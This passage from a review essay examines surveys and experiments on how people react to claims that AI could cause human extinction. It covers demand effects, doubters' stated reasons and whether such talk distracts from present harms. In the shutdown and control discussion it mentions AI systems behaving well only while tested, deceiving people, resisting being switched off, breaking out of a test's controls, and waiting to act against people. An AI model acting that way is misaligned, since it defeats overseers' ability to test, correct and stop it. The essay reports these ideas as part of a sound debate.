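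The audience was far from typical. Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026), the page advertising the event, described the race to build superhuman AI as having put humanity "on the path to extinction". The people it attracted gave a mean estimate of about 50% before Soares spoke, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. They may have been unusually ready to agree with him, and they had less room to raise their estimates than people who start at 5%.

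Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and some may have lost interest or disliked what they heard. If none of the 40 changed their views, the average rise across everyone who answered the first survey was 4.4 points rather than 6.4. To cancel the rise, they would have had to lower their estimates by an average of 14 points. That seems unlikely, so their absence probably exaggerates the rise but doesn't explain all of it.

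Soares had an interest in the result, as a co-author of both the study and the book and as president of an institute that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. The counts are simple enough that his involvement probably did not distort them. It could matter more in other ways, since a talk that changed nobody's views might not have been published, and the same talk might not work as well with a less practised speaker.

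Attendees described their earlier knowledge only after the talk, which is the most serious weakness for the question of newcomers. Suppose two people had each read a couple of articles about AI risk. One might learn from the talk how little those articles explained, and tick "a little". The other might find the talk unconvincing, feel she had heard it all before, and tick "a great deal". The table would then show people who knew less changing their views more, although the two had started with the same knowledge. A question about earlier knowledge in the first survey would have avoided this.

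### Giving the answer the speaker wants

The Harvard audience answered the same questions on their phones before and after an hour-long talk on why everyone might die. After the talk, everyone could tell which answer the speaker hoped for. The survey was anonymous, which makes it easier to disappoint a speaker, but people may still adjust their answers out of politeness or to feel consistent with having been a good listener.

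Kestin and Soares acknowledge this risk but argue that people really did update their beliefs, because those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them. This is weak evidence, since someone who wants to please the speaker would also report more confidence, and an hour spent on any subject is likely to leave people feeling better informed about it. Confidence rose even among people whose estimates stayed the same.

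The study's likelihood ratios don't help either. For the 15 people who had heard a little, Kestin and Soares report odds of 512 to 1 in favour of an upward shift. Nine of the 15 moved, all upward, and the chance of nine coin tosses all landing heads is 1 in 512. This is good evidence that the nine didn't move at random, but the ratio would be the same if all nine had moved out of politeness.

In online surveys, demand effects may be smaller than this suggests. In a 2019 paper, the political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson tested for them in five surveys with more than 12,000 respondents. Telling some respondents what the researchers expected to find made almost no difference to the results. Even paying people to give the expected answers did not reliably produce them.

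The AI Impacts survey fits that finding. Participants read in the introduction that they should expect an argument that AI was dangerous, and 15% still lowered their estimates. The sham text about music also gives a rough measure of demand effects, because its readers saw the same introduction but no argument that AI was dangerous. Any average rise among them must have come from the introduction, from chance or from thinking about the question for longer. Eight of the ten real arguments did better than the sham at raising estimates, so they may have had an effect beyond these, though the comparison is rough with about 45 readers per text.

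The Harvard study deserves more suspicion because its participants, unlike Mummolo and Peterson's, had just met the researcher, and because they answered the same question twice. Most survey experiments ask the main question only once. People who answer it twice can see which change would count as success.

### Do newcomers move most?

There is good reason to expect a first encounter to change people's views more than later ones. The idea that a trained system can end up with goals its makers did not intend is new information to someone who has never heard it, but someone who has heard it ten times has already taken it into account and should not become more worried on hearing it again. In Zaller's terms, one extra consideration also makes more difference to a person who holds four than to a person who holds forty.

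The Harvard figures fit this expectation, but the groups are small. Of the people who had heard a little, 60% moved up, compared with 39% of those who had heard a moderate amount and 22% of those who had heard a great deal. The difference between 60% and 39% could easily be chance, but the difference between 60% and 22% probably isn't. The less familiar people were more likely to move up, but those who did so didn't move further. The nine who had heard a little and moved up rose by about 20 points each, roughly one range on the questionnaire. The 12 who had heard a moderate amount and moved up must have risen by more than 25 points each on average, because their whole group had a mean shift of +10 even though three people in it went down.

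Experts' views seem hard to change, though the evidence is thin here too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* describes an experiment within a survey of 111 people working or studying in AI. Each was randomly assigned to read one of three warnings or an ordinary news story about AI that did not mention extinction. Participants showed a slight trend towards more concern, with no clear difference between the four texts. Only 87 people reached the final questions, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. Many of these experts were also fairly new to the arguments. For example, 63% had little or no familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as staying switched on. The small change in this group suggests that people new to the arguments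 do not always change their views much.

Comparing the Observatory's first study with the AI Impacts survey also suggests that a single item may change people's estimates less when the claim is already familiar. In the Observatory's study, in late 2022, when few people had heard the claim from news coverage, the mean estimate rose by 6.8 points after one item. In the AI Impacts survey, in 2024, after many more headlines, it rose by 1.3 points. But the Observatory used whole articles and videos with famous names in them, while AI Impacts used a few lines of bare argument, and that alone could explain the difference.

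People who know a little about the arguments probably change their minds more often than people who know a lot, at least when they hear the whole case. How much more often is unknown, and so is whether the pattern extends to people who know nothing. It may not, because a person has to take in a message as well as accept it to be persuaded, and people who pay little attention to public affairs take in less of what they hear. Zaller and others before him found that, for many political messages, people who pay a moderate amount of attention change their minds most. This effect is hidden in a lecture hall, because everyone there has come to listen.

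### What a test of first encounters would need

Real first encounters look little like any of these studies. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes how Molly Kinder was scrolling through social media on her walk home from her children's school when posts by AI insiders about human extinction stopped her. Nobody had asked her to estimate the risk beforehand or was checking that she read to the end. A realistic experiment would put a few such posts in an ordinary-looking feed and let people scroll past them.

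The first difficulty is finding people who have not heard the claim without revealing it to them. Researchers could show participants a list of terms from many subjects, including "superintelligence" and "AI alignment", and ask which they recognise. This would detect some familiarity with the debate while revealing little about the study's subject. Adding a few invented terms would identify people who claim to recognise terms they don't know. An open question about what might cause human extinction would help to exclude people who already have AI in mind, who made up about a third of the Observatory's American sample by August 2026. Some people who passed both checks would still have met the idea in fiction such as *The Terminator*, so the study would test a first encounter with the claim as a serious warning.

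The screening should come some weeks before the experiment and cover several other subjects, so that people don't connect the two. Researchers would then split both newcomers and people who know the arguments among three feeds. One would contain the warning. Another would contain posts about AI that don't mention extinction, to show the effect of just thinking about AI. The third would announce a warning but give no reasons, as the sham text about music did, to show how much people respond to the announcement alone.

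Half the participants in every group should skip the first round of questions. If the warning has the same effect on them as on the others, answering beforehand did not distort the result. The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed this design in 1949, and it is useful here because the first questions can themselves introduce people to the claim in the warning. A second survey, apparently unconnected with the first, could ask everyone again a few days later, when they have less reason to please the researchers.

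Such a study would have to be large. Suppose that people's estimates typically differ from the average by about 25 points, and that the warning raises them by 3. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, researchers would need about 1,100 people who see the warning and 1,100 who don't. To detect that newcomers move 3 points more than other people, they would need about 2,200 in each of four groups: newcomers with and without the warning, and familiar people with and without it. If one adult in ten is a newcomer, they would have to screen 44,000 people to find the 4,400 newcomers, and the third feed would require more. Adjusting for people's first-round answers would reduce these numbers somewhat, but only half the participants would have given them.

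Newcomers are also becoming harder to find. Researchers could recruit teenagers, some of whom first hear of the subject each year, but they would need permission from the parents and would have to tell them what the teenagers would be shown. Some of the teenagers would then hear the claim at home before the experiment began.

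## Why people doubt the claim when they first hear it

Most people who read an argument for AI risk in the AI Impacts survey kept the estimate they started with, and some lowered it. Campaigners report stronger resistance in person. According to PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, most people first respond with "a mix of ridicule, denial and disbelief", though PauseAI gives no figures. A 2023 survey in which Americans explained their doubts in their own words provides better evidence. Many of them had probably already seen headlines about the claim, so their answers are only a rough guide to first reactions.

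### What doubters wrote

Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, which calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a later Rethink Priorities study, asked 1,101 other US adults on Prolific whether they agreed with the statement and why, then analysed the responses of the 342 who disagreed. These people had a median age of 30, and the study did not weight their answers, so the results may not hold for American doubters in general.

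One researcher sorted the explanations into recurring themes, and a second reviewed and recoded them. An explanation could count towards several themes, but only for what it stated outright. For instance, "AI is nothing to worry about" did not count as denying that AI could cause extinction.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
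| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not intelligent, conscious or independent enough | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The statement's wording probably helped make "other problems matter more" the most common objection. It mentions nuclear war and pandemics, and many people objected to the comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Someone who thinks that could still want governments to act on AI. But many also brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Among people younger than the median age, 43% said other problems mattered more, compared with 28% of older people. Chance would not easily explain that gap, even allowing for the number of themes the researchers compared.

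The 23.4% is a share of the people who disagreed with the statement, about 80 people or 7% of everyone surveyed. One reader took it to mean that only 23% of people disbelieve that AI could cause extinction, and David Moss of Rethink Priorities corrected the mistake. Far more than 7% of people have doubts. In an earlier survey by the same organisation, 13% gave extinction from AI no chance at all, and about 30% gave it 4% or less.

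Rethink Priorities also warns that the reasons people gave may be rationalisations. Someone might dislike thinking about death, or suspect that AI companies are advertising, but write that climate change is more urgent because that sounds more reasonable. Others may have several objections and mention only one, so answering it would not change their minds. Researchers could test this by responding to each person's stated reason and asking again, but this survey had no follow-up question.

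### Facts and priorities

Some people doubt the warning because they think humans will always control AI. Others, who would rather spend the money on climate change, may accept every factual claim in the warning. Evidence that AI systems evade controls is relevant to the first objection, but it does not show what the money would achieve if governments spent it on AI instead of the climate.

People can think that the risks of AI are overstated and still think they deserve concern. In the 2025 survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both statements.

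Most people also seem to set a high bar for putting the prevention of extinction first. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%. But people thought the chance would have to be about 30% before preventing extinction should be society's highest priority, and giving them reasons to rank it higher had little effect. By that standard, an argument that doubled someone's estimate from 5% to 10% would not persuade them to put preventing extinction first. The bar for supporting the Center for AI Safety's statement should be lower, since a problem can be a priority without being the highest one, and the same people wanted society to devote much more to preventing extinction.

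People who discuss AI for a living disagree mostly about how the world works. Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models in *Why They Disagree* (2025) to compare what optimistic and pessimistic guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about existential risk. Of the underlying disagreements, 40% were about what causes what, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and only 11% about values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

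These percentages are rough because the models had to infer many values that speakers left unstated. The contrast with the public may also come from the questions. Rethink Priorities asked whether AI should be a priority, which probably led people to answer in terms of priorities.

### Earlier alarms that came to nothing

Noah Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, describes months of trying to persuade friends and family that AI could be catastrophic. Many replied that people always predict disaster from new technology and it never comes. Wilson admits there are plenty of examples, including the printing press, vaccines, the internet and earlier waves of automation. One of Rethink Priorities' respondents had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years later it had not.

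Wilson found two replies that often helped. One was that no law of nature guarantees that people will always pull through. The other was that the world avoided nuclear disaster partly because so many people worried about it. Saying that experts were concerned helped with only some people. Wilson calls all this anecdotal and writes in the acknowledgements that friends and family may have been "just too polite to tell me to stop", so it is hard to know how many listeners changed their minds.

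According to algon33 in *The doomers were right*, LeCun has compared fears about AI with old fears about coffee. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objects that people also ignored warnings that turned out to be right, such as those about tobacco and leaded petrol. The record would favour the doubters only if false alarms outnumbered correct warnings that were ignored, and Alexander thinks nobody has shown that they do. Even coffee is a poor example of a false alarm, because kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people did use them to organise revolutions. Alexander admits that the worried side also argues from a single case, which proves just as little, when it recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one.

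Still, the doubters have a point if they use the record of past alarms only as a starting estimate. Suppose that 1 in 100 alarms about a new technology turns out to be right, and that the evidence for this one is ten times as likely to exist if the danger is real as if it isn't. The chance that this alarm is right is then about 9%, which is low but well above zero. The fact that humanity has not gone extinct before is also weak evidence that it won't, because nobody would be around to record an extinction.

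The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI is similar enough to earlier technologies that we should expect it to spread in similar ways, often slowly, unless specific evidence suggests otherwise. The AI Futures Project, which expects much faster progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by recalling the arguments about Covid in early March 2020. Some people then extrapolated from the growth in cases, while others relied on the fact that most alarms come to nothing, and the second approach failed badly. The group concedes that it could be accused of picking a favourable example, since the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet was about nothing. The two sides therefore disagree about whether there is already enough specific evidence to expect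 AI to depart from the usual pattern.

### It sounds like science fiction

Only about 10 of the 342 people called the idea science fiction, although others may have thought so and put it more politely. One suspected that worried people "watch a little too many sci fi movies". This argument has some merit. If films have made machine uprisings easy to imagine, many people would believe in them even if the danger were imaginary, so the number of believers is weaker evidence of danger than it seems.

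But an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives the example of viruses, which were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, although biological warfare later became a real risk. The example shows that a danger can be real even if it sounds bizarre, which answers people who have no other objection to AI existential risk. It gives no reason to think that this risk is real. For that, a doubter needs evidence unrelated to films, such as how AI systems behave in tests.

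### Software and the physical world

Two of the 342 doubted that AI could do much harm without a physical presence. This objection, as stated, is weak because software already controls machines. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant by changing their speed. Software can also act through people by paying, deceiving or threatening them. One of the texts Wilson gave readers describes hypothetical companies whose human managers carry out an AI's instructions without understanding what they are for.

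A stronger version of the objection is that killing everyone is much harder than harming people. Making a biological weapon takes materials and equipment, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the best place to stop such weapons is where people buy these things. An AI would also need power stations, chip factories and people to repair them. Until robots could do that work, killing everyone would soon stop the AI as well.

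The AI Futures Project accepts that building robots and refitting factories would slow AI down, but thinks very capable AI would help overcome these obstacles. If so, the obstacles give people some protection for a time. A system good at planning would have reason to wait until it no longer needed people before acting against them.

### Why not switch it off?

One respondent admitted to not fully understanding AI and asked why people couldn't just shut off the computer running it. In the 2025 survey, 35% of experts also agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

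Narayanan and Kapoor give the best reasons for doubting the claim. They argue that people would have many chances to switch off a dangerous system while it was still weak, because a system has to do well at less important decisions before an organisation trusts it with important ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

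This works only if the system misbehaves while it is still weak. A system that behaved well whenever people were testing it would pass every stage. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models already show some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help people detect it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some support to both sides. It happened during a test, when Narayanan and Kapoor would want dangerous behaviour to appear, but the test's controls did not contain it.

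The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and shutdown are useful while AI is at about human level. It compares relying on them beyond that point to using a good password to defend yourself against a national intelligence agency. Governments that face such an opponent also have to make sure their own staff are loyal, and the equivalent for AI is making sure the system has safe goals in the first place.

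People might also be unwilling to switch off an AI system even when they could. In the story that Wilson used, so many companies and countries depend on AI that any that gave it up would fall behind. A hospital that relied on AI to run its pharmacy could not simply switch it off. This seems the most useful reply for a newcomer, because it doesn't depend on the AI being cunning, and most people have seen how hard it is for an office to work when the internet goes down.

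### Too early to worry

About one in five of the doubters said that AI was not a threat yet. Similarly, 42% of experts in the 2025 survey agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. Moss found it striking that so many people treated AI's present weakness as enough reason not to worry now. They may have assumed there would be time to respond later.

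The argument for waiting is that early preparation can be useless. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not have predicted electricity or computers, let alone prepared for them. The AI Futures Project responds that some problems, such as antibiotic resistance and government debt, became harder to solve because earlier generations put them off. Both are right about some problems. Waiting makes sense when it will teach us a lot and do little harm, but not when the solution takes longer to develop than the danger.

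The weakness of current AI is a much poorer reason for doubt than it was in 2023. That year, one respondent thought the danger was remote because Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message, and another because AI was "just taking information and rewriting it". Three years later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Anyone who said "not yet" because AI was too weak should by now be more worried or have a different reason for doubt.

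### A tiny chance of a vast harm

People who hear that AI might destroy humanity's whole future can reasonably suspect that someone is using a huge number to trick them. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. Suppose a stranger says that a quadrillion future people will never live unless you hand over £10, and you think the chance that this is true is one in a billion. The expected loss is a million lives, so it seems that you should pay. Nearly everyone would refuse, and they would be right to distrust reasoning that lets anyone win an argument by naming a bigger number.

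The usual reply is that the chance is not tiny. The median AI researcher gives a 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. If that is right, and extinction makes up even a fifth of it, the expected loss is 80 million of the 8 billion people alive today, not counting future people. Some respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a median estimate of 1 in 30 million, which implies an expected loss of about 270 lives. Someone who believes that figure has good reason to care more about road safety. So people who seem to disagree about priorities are often really disagreeing about the probability.

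Narayanan and Kapoor object that the higher figures have no basis. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and poker players can calculate their odds from the cards, but there is no list of past AI catastrophes and no precise model of a future one. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Asking language models for an estimate does not solve the problem. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models to the question that the AI researchers had answered, but the models learned from what people have written, so their agreement adds little evidence.

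But a number with no firm basis could be too low as easily as too high. The AI Futures Project notes that skilled forecasters have disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war, and nobody takes this as a reason to ignore nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a speculative risk is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Astronomers took more measurements, which settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want more research on AI's risks. They mainly object to restrictions on who may build powerful AI, which they think would do harm if the danger is not real. A doubter who rejects those restrictions could still support the research.

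### Do doubters know less?

After the conversations, Wilson thought that sceptics mostly don't understand what the risks are. To test whether explaining them would help, Wilson had 100 people read one of four short texts, and 79 said it made them more concerned. But the questionnaire offered three degrees of "more concerned" and only one of "less concerned", and 20 of the readers were friends and family.

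*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, seems to support Wilson, since it found the least concern among those who knew least about safety concepts. According to the abstract, 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well, and more had at least heard the term. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

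The gap looks larger for "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts familiar with the term, 15% (about 4 of 26) thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. But the survey included ten safety researchers, whose job requires knowing such terms. If all ten knew this one and none of them thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, then about 4 of the other 16 experts who knew the term did, or 25%. In so small a group, the difference between 25% and 41% could easily be chance.

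One explanation is that ignorance keeps concern low. An expert who has never heard why a system might resist being switched off has little reason to expect it to. An equally plausible explanation is that people who are already worried read about safety, while people who think the risk is nonsense don't. Both could be true, since a little worry could lead to some reading, and the reading to more worry. Narayanan and Kapoor know these arguments well and remain unconvinced, so knowledge doesn't guarantee concern.

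The same survey found that the most concerned experts knew slightly less about the engineering side of machine learning. A sceptic could use this to argue that people fear AI because they don't know how it works. That conclusion may be too quick, as may the claim that doubters would worry if they read more. The survey's reading experiment can't show which is right, because reading a short extract is a poor substitute for knowing a field. A university could learn more by using a lottery to admit students to an oversubscribed course on AI safety, then comparing how worried the admitted and rejected applicants were a year later.

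## How talk of extinction or of present harms changes concern

The most common reason Americans gave Rethink Priorities for disagreeing with the Center for AI Safety's statement was that other problems matter more. Some critics make a stronger claim, which researchers call the distraction hypothesis. They argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI does today, such as biased decisions, disinformation and lost jobs, and so makes those harms harder to deal with.

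### Who might be distracted

An influential version of this argument appeared in June 2023, a few weeks after the statement, in Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The journal's editors wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to develop AI, which brings tech companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also complained that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. That summer, several AI researchers wrote in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that regulators, the public and other researchers might be distracted by talk of extinction.

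Critics were still making the argument in 2026. The BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* described the theory that companies benefit from keeping people fixated on an apocalypse. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that she saw a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with cigarette makers, who responded to the evidence against smoking in the 1950s by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with future dangers.

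Müller and Spielkamp, writing for the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, give a more philosophical reason in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They object to multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future lives, because anyone who reasons this way will put extinction first whatever else is happening. They accept that work on present risks and work on future risks could in theory support each other, but not while funders and officials rely on this calculation. This is a fair criticism of some philanthropists, but it has little to do with newspaper readers, who seldom reason this way, and it doesn't apply to those who fear extinction because of what it would do to their own children.

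### Three experiments with headlines

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi, ran the main test of whether talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, none of whom took part twice. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

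Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All the headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in subject.

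Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. For each outcome, they rated how likely AI was to cause it or be able to cause it, how likely it was to happen within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Clear after correction? |
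|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | yes |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | no |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | no |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | no |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | no |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | no |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | narrowly no |
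| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | no |

The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. If the headlines had no effect, about three of the 69 tests would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

A change of 0.25 on a five-point scale is equivalent to one reader in four moving up by one point and nobody else moving. The extinction headlines therefore had a modest effect on what people thought AI could do to humanity. The headlines do not seem to have distracted people from present harms. Distraction should have lowered the ratings of those harms, but they rose in six of the table's seven rows on present harms, though usually by too little to rule out chance.

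The exception is the fall of 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in May, when people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened. A distraction effect might look like this, since a biased hiring program seems less important next to the end of humanity. The larger June experiment did not reproduce the fall. Averaging the two results gives a fall of about 0.15 points, give or take about 0.2, so the effect, if there is one, is small.

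The fall might have disappeared for a reason other than chance. In May each person rated one statement of each kind, but in June everyone rated all of them, so even the control group had to think about existential harms. If the comparison makes present harms look small, the June questionnaire would have had that effect in every group and hidden the difference between them. The impact question is also a poor measure. On average, participants rated existential and present harms as having about the same impact, which is hard to believe if they took the question literally.

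In all four groups, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones. Hoes announced the findings on X by saying that people consistently put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomes the result and objects to the phrase, but points out that the phrase makes the finding more credible, because a researcher who uses it is unlikely to have wanted to defend warnings of extinction.

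### Ratings and attention

People can rate every danger highly, so ratings are a poor measure of attention. A reader might normally mention biased algorithms when a friend brings up AI, but mention extinction instead after a week of headlines about it. If a researcher then asks her to rate algorithmic bias, the question reminds her of it, and she may give it the same 8 out of 10 as before, even though the headlines had drawn her attention away from it.

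Researchers could test this better by showing people the headlines and, a day later, asking them to name the biggest problem with AI in their own words. If a smaller share of them named a present harm than in the control group, the headlines would have distracted them from such harms, even if their ratings of those harms stayed high.

Participants also answered within minutes of reading, and by 2024 most of them must have come across the idea of dangerous AI before. Hoes and Gilardi therefore measured the effect of five more headlines, not the effect of a first encounter. Nobody has tested whether people whose first idea of AI's dangers is extinction are slower to take an interest in biased software afterwards, or start to notice every kind of AI story.

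In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. This wording is more cautious than the paper's title and fits the evidence better.

### Newsrooms, funders and lawmakers

Even if talk of extinction distracted no reader from present harms, it could still take up space on a newspaper's front page, money in a foundation's budget or a parliamentary committee's time. Survey experiments cannot detect this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

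Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out this institutional argument and examined it step by step. In their version, talk of extinction has four effects that distract from present harms: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to direct discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for technology that does not yet exist.

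Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any of it. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply, and that it also explains why more people began to worry about extinction. Executives had influence long before they spoke of extinction, and in other industries they have typically played down risks. As for politicians, President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. (One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.)

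Funding for work on present harms also continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. That November, ten American philanthropies announced that they would spend more than $200 million to address AI's present harms. Müller and Spielkamp point instead to the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had directed to AI safety research. That funding would be a distraction only if some of it would otherwise have gone to work on present harms.

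All this evidence is hard to interpret because attention to AI in general was growing so fast. Suppose a committee spent 10 hours on AI in 2022, all of it on present harms, and 40 hours in 2023, with 25 on present harms and 15 on extinction. Present harms got more than twice as much time as before. But if the committee would have spent 40 hours on present harms had extinction never come up, talk of extinction took 15 hours away from them. If the committee went beyond 10 hours only because it feared extinction, present harms gained 15 hours. The totals are the same either way, so they cannot show whether talk of extinction reduced or increased the time spent on present harms.

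Some agendas have a fixed amount of room. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together, so anyone who wanted to discuss biased policing software at a roundtable on risk had to share that one with other subjects. The organisers had explained beforehand that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be such trade-offs between existential risk and present harms, but do not think they are large.

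### Articles about benefits or harms

Articles about nearer harms can also change opinion, probably more than a few headlines do. In an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025, American researchers wrote two mock news articles of just over 400 words. One, "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", described more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets and personalised teaching. The other covered the same subjects but warned of errors, surveillance and pupils who never learn to write. A control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

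Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, whether future advances in AI would be bad or good for jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. Compared with the control group, readers of the positive article gave ratings 0.40 points higher, and readers of the negative one 0.80 points lower. The negative article also strengthened support for federal regulation, but only by 0.21 points. It made people slightly less confident that science solves problems, while the positive article did not affect that confidence.

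The comparison with the control group is flawed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. This left 1,330 people in the control group and only 829 and 877 in the two article groups. If the groups started at the same size, the rule removed about a third of the article readers, presumably the least patient ones. The same rule applied to both article groups, so the 1.2-point gap between them is more reliable evidence.

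The effect may have been so large because the article was long. An earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, used a single sentence for each view. Of those who read the negative sentence, that AI "could spell the end of humanity", 55% supported developing AI, compared with 59% of those who read the positive one. But the 400-word article was about ordinary life and the short negative sentence was about extinction, so we can't tell from these results whether people respond more to longer texts or to nearer dangers.

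### Describing AI as if it were human

Some critics blame the language of AI coverage for making extinction seem plausible. A reader who keeps hearing that a system "thinks" and "decides" may find it easier to imagine one deciding to wipe out humanity. Hou and colleagues tested whether such words affect readers by editing explanatory articles into two versions. One version states that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". They made similar pairs about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on sites such as YouTube.

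When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 of 13 measures, including whether humans might lose control of AI. The evidence was inconclusive on the remaining measure, whether AI could match human teachers. Reading seven or eight pages of human-like wording does not seem to frighten people, though years of exposure might. However, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) found that readers in Germany trusted AI somewhat more as a source of scientific information when an article described it in machine-like terms.

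Hou and colleagues' "Doomsday" packet of three articles on catastrophic risk provides a small test of whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms and companies' responsibility for them. If it does, the packet's readers should have become less inclined to blame developers when an AI system causes harm. The data were about three times more probable if their views on this had not changed than if they had. For their views on AI replacing human workers, the data were seven times more probable if there had been no change. The group was small and Hou and colleagues did not compare it with the other groups, so the evidence against distraction is modest.

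These readers did use slightly more human-like language when they described a chatbot conversation afterwards. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the ratio is only 2.7 to 1, and they call a ratio of 2.9 to 1 weak in the next comparison.

### Fear and something to do about it

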